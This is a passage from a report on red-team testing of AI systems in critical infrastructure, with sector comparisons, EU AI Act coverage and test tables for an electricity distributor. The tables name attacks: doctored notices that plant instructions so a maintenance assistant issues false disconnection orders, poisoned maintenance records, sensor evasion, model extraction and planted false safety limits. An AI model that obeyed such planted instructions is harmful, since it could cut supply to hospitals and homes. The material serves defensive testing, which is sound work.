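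| Transport | US agencies have told designated railways to run a programme for assessing their defences | Strong in safety engineering, mixed in security | Cause a collision, or strand passengers and freight |

Finance has the most demanding security test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires threat-led penetration testing for firms that regulators select. Testers study which criminals or states are likely to attack the firm and how, then imitate them for at least twelve weeks without most staff knowing. DORA has no separate test for AI, but if a bank uses an AI agent in an important service, such as approving payments, the testers can target it.

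The American grid rules are a better model for an electric utility than DORA, whose tests take place on live systems. If a live test leaves people without heating overnight, the distributor can't undo the harm in the way a bank can often reverse a wrong payment. The American rules let an operator run the active test on a test system, provided it documents how that system differs from the real one. They mostly don't cover local distribution, so a distributor would be following them by choice.

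Pendleton and colleagues contrast an AI failure at a bank, which might produce an unneeded fraud alert, with one at a utility, which might cut off power and water. The comparison somewhat understates the risk at banks, since a model that wrongly froze a million accounts would also do serious harm. For testers, it is more useful to compare what each service can safely do when its AI fails. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight or a ventilator can't. A water utility can supply customers from its storage tanks for some hours, but an electricity distributor has almost no stored electricity. The tests for each sector should therefore begin with its safe state and check that the service can reach it without the AI.

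Realistic test data is also a problem in health care. Copying real patient records into a replica creates another place they could leak from, while invented records may not include the odd abbreviations and gaps that confuse a model. Hospital testers should spend more time on membership inference than the distributor's testers need to. In January 2025, the US health department proposed requiring a penetration test every year, and these checks would fit naturally into that test.

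### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will impose security requirements on AI systems in several of these sectors. Recital 55 treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must, among other things, withstand attempts to alter their behaviour, including poisoning and evasion. The company that puts the system on the market has most of the obligations, while the operator must supervise and monitor it.

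The EU has postponed these duties, among others, and for infrastructure they now start on 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the date doesn't depend on when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

It is less clear whether the duties would cover the distributor. A safety component directly protects equipment or people, but the service can function without it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The transformer model looks similar, since it warns of failures that can start fires, but a supplier could argue that the model only helps schedule inspections. The Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once, a test that McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure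 Spotlight* calls "a narrow gateway".

The maintenance assistant probably falls outside the Act's high-risk category, because its supplier sells it to answer questions and open work orders. But it is the easier of the two systems to use in an attack on the grid, so an operator that tested only systems in that category could leave its most exposed system untested.

The Act also leaves a gap for old systems. According to Legal 500, a system in use before the start date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. In a sector where equipment lasts for decades, a monitoring model installed in November 2027 could stay exempt for a long time. The distributor would need legal advice on whether retraining the model every year counts as a significant change. It would be wiser to ask for the same test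 evidence whether or not the Act applies.

### One core or five separate guides

A government could write one set of testing guidance for all infrastructure, or each sector could write its own. With separate guides, a water engineer would find familiar equipment and the right regulator in one document, without pages about patient records. General documents also tend to be vague. The joint principles, for example, have only a single line on red teaming.

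But the attacks hardly change between sectors. A planted instruction works the same way on a hospital's assistant and on the distributor's, and the same supplier may sell to both. With five guides, that supplier would have to run five slightly different tests and write five reports, and a correction to one guide might take years to reach the others. Sheh and Stanley want their profile to reconcile the terms that AI and infrastructure specialists use, which would be harder if each sector had already chosen its own vocabulary.

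The parts that do change are mostly about conditions, such as where a test may run and which result should stop a project. That favours a common core with a short supplement for each sector:

| Topic | Common core | Electricity supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Definitions, methods and how to count successes | Realistic limits for altered gas, load and temperature readings |
| Place | Start on a test system | Which checks may run at a live substation, and in which months |
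| Harm | Describe the worst outcome | Loss of supply to hospitals, water pumps and homes that depend on medical equipment |
| Fallback | Show that the service works without the AI | Inspect by oil sample and dispatch crews by radio |
| Reporting | Version, access, attempts and severity | Which grid authority to tell, and how soon |

NIST has already used this approach in cybersecurity. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a draft profile that adds AI priorities to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The draft shows that guidance can be layered this way, but it doesn't show whether operators find the result easy to use.

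The main weakness of a core document with sector supplements is that someone has to read both, and a utility with three technical staff may not read either. Sector bodies such as WaterISAC could solve this by publishing a merged edition that keeps the core text word for word, so that suppliers can still rely on it. Supplements could also arrive late, so the core should be usable alone, with cautious defaults such as "no attacks on live equipment" that a sector can relax. The finance supplement may only need to list AI scenarios for the tests that DORA already requires.

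### Small operators and shared testing

A town water utility might serve 9,000 people with five employees, one of whom looks after the computers on Fridays. It can't hire a red team or build a replica. Robb reports that staff at utilities and power plants commonly use ChatGPT and similar tools, and that they find ways around a ban, so employees may be using AI even if managers think the utility doesn't. Its first job is to ask employees which tools they use and what they type into them.

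The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, too many for CISA's red team to visit, but small operators can share tests. If forty utilities use the same assistant and an outside test costs $80,000, each pays $2,000. Together they can also ask the supplier for access that it would refuse any one of them. The tester examines the product in its usual configuration, and every member gets the report.

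Some joint work of this kind has begun in electricity. NLR, the US national laboratory formerly called NREL, attacks AI models in a shared simulated network as part of a project on protecting solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. The research arm of America's rural electric cooperatives takes part. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* also describes a red-teaming framework and a testbed with real hardware that the laboratory is developing with Cornell Tech for AI in power distribution. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) is working with industry to find weaknesses in AI meant for the grid, through a project called AMARANTH. These projects develop methods and tools, so a small cooperative can't yet simply book a test through them.

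A shared report has two drawbacks. It would show an attacker how to get into forty utilities at once, so the group needs tight control over who reads it. It also can't cover what each utility has changed, and one that gave the assistant an administrator's account would be unsafe however well the product had done. Every member should therefore do a few local checks, which two people can finish in a day:

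- list everything the AI system can read, change or send, and remove what it doesn't need
- upload a harmless marked document from outside and see where it turns up
- enter a false request by hand and see who stops it
- run a shift with the AI switched off

A utility that can't manage even these should keep AI away from its pumps and chemicals, and use it only for work that someone checks before it is acted on. This is less convenient, but the utility then doesn't need a testing programme it could never afford.

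### A test plan for the distributor

The distributor has more staff than the town utility but less money than a bank. Its plan forbids attacks on live equipment. Each blocking result stops only one use of a system, so managers aren't tempted to ignore a bad result to avoid switching everything off. The main exercise takes place in September, which leaves time for repairs before the cold weather.

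For the transformer model, the use at stake is permission to postpone routine inspections of units that the model scores as healthy:

| Attack or check | Tester | Place | Frequency | Result that blocks use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift gas, load and temperature readings to hide failing units (evasion) | Supplier, within limits set by the distributor's engineers; Mjölnir if available | Copy of the model | Before purchase and after each retraining | More than 5 of 200 failing units hidden from both the model and the other checks |
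| Make a sensor repeat last week's readings | The distributor's OT staff | Test bench with a spare sensor | Yearly, and after any change to sensors | No alert within 24 hours |
| Push healthy units over the alarm threshold | Hired tester | Copy of the model | Yearly | The inspection team would reach a failing unit after its deadline |
| Alter maintenance records before retraining (poisoning) | The distributor tests who can alter records; the supplier retrains a copy | Copy of the records and model | Before each retraining | The altered records pass review and the copy misses more failing units of any type |
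| Copy the model through ordinary queries (extraction) | Hired tester | Test version of the user interface | Yearly | A close copy that nobody notices; this blocks outside access to exact scores |
| Install an altered model file | The distributor's IT staff | Test server | Each delivery | The server accepts the file |
| Work without the model | Inspection engineers | Live operations, with no change to equipment | Twice a year | The team can't produce a sound inspection list within a day |

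The limit is 5 in 200 on the assumption that the old inspection schedule misses about the same share of failing units. If the model misses more than the schedule does when attacked, the distributor shouldn't switch to it. Another operator would need to work out the limit from its own records. The engineers should also check which units the attack hid, because hiding even one that supplies a hospital could be enough reason to block the model's use.

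The assistant has several permissions, and each can fail separately:

| Attack or check | Tester | Place | Frequency | Result that blocks use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a doctored notice to cause a false disconnection order | Two hired testers and a transformer engineer | Replica | Each September, and after any change to the model, tools or permissions | Any false order gets past the inspection-record check; the assistant loses the work-order tool |
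| Enter false orders by hand | Maintenance staff | Replica | Every three months | Same as above |
| Ask for an order that the user has no authority to open | The distributor's IT staff | Replica | After each change to permissions | Any such order opens |
| Press engineers to approve a false order | Hired testers, with engineers who have agreed | Replica | Each September | An approved false order would reach a crew without another check |
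| Extract confidential prices | Hired testers | Replica with invented prices | Each September | Any invented price appears; the assistant loses access to contracts |
| Plant a false moisture limit in a manual | Hired testers; a transformer engineer grades the answers | Replica | Each September, and when a new supplier joins | The assistant repeats the limit without a warning; engineers must take safety limits from approved manuals |
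| Break in through a stolen account | CISA or a hired red team | Live office network, then the replica | Every three years | Nobody notices before the team can alter the assistant's instructions or documents |
| Look for backdoors and test resistance to planted instructions | Developer, with an outside evaluator | The developer's own systems | Each new model version | No results for the version in use; the assistant may answer questions but not use tools |
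| Work without the assistant | Maintenance staff | Live operations | Twice a year | Staff can't find the right manual or open an urgent order by hand |

The decision in the first test depends on whether the inspection-record check rejects the assistant's false orders. The test sets no permitted rate for those orders, because even 300 failed attacks would be consistent with a success rate of nearly 1%. The testers still record how often the assistant follows the notice, because a sudden rise after an update would be a reason to call the supplier.

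The control manager who can stop the September exercise should also be able to withdraw a permission after a blocking result, without waiting for a committee. Restoring it should require a retest and the signature of someone more senior. Otherwise, in January, when crews are busy and the assistant saves them time, all the pressure will be to keep or restore the permission.

If the distributor can't afford the whole plan this winter, it should enter false orders by hand, replay old readings from a spare sensor, and run one shift with both systems off. Its own staff can do all three tests in about a week.
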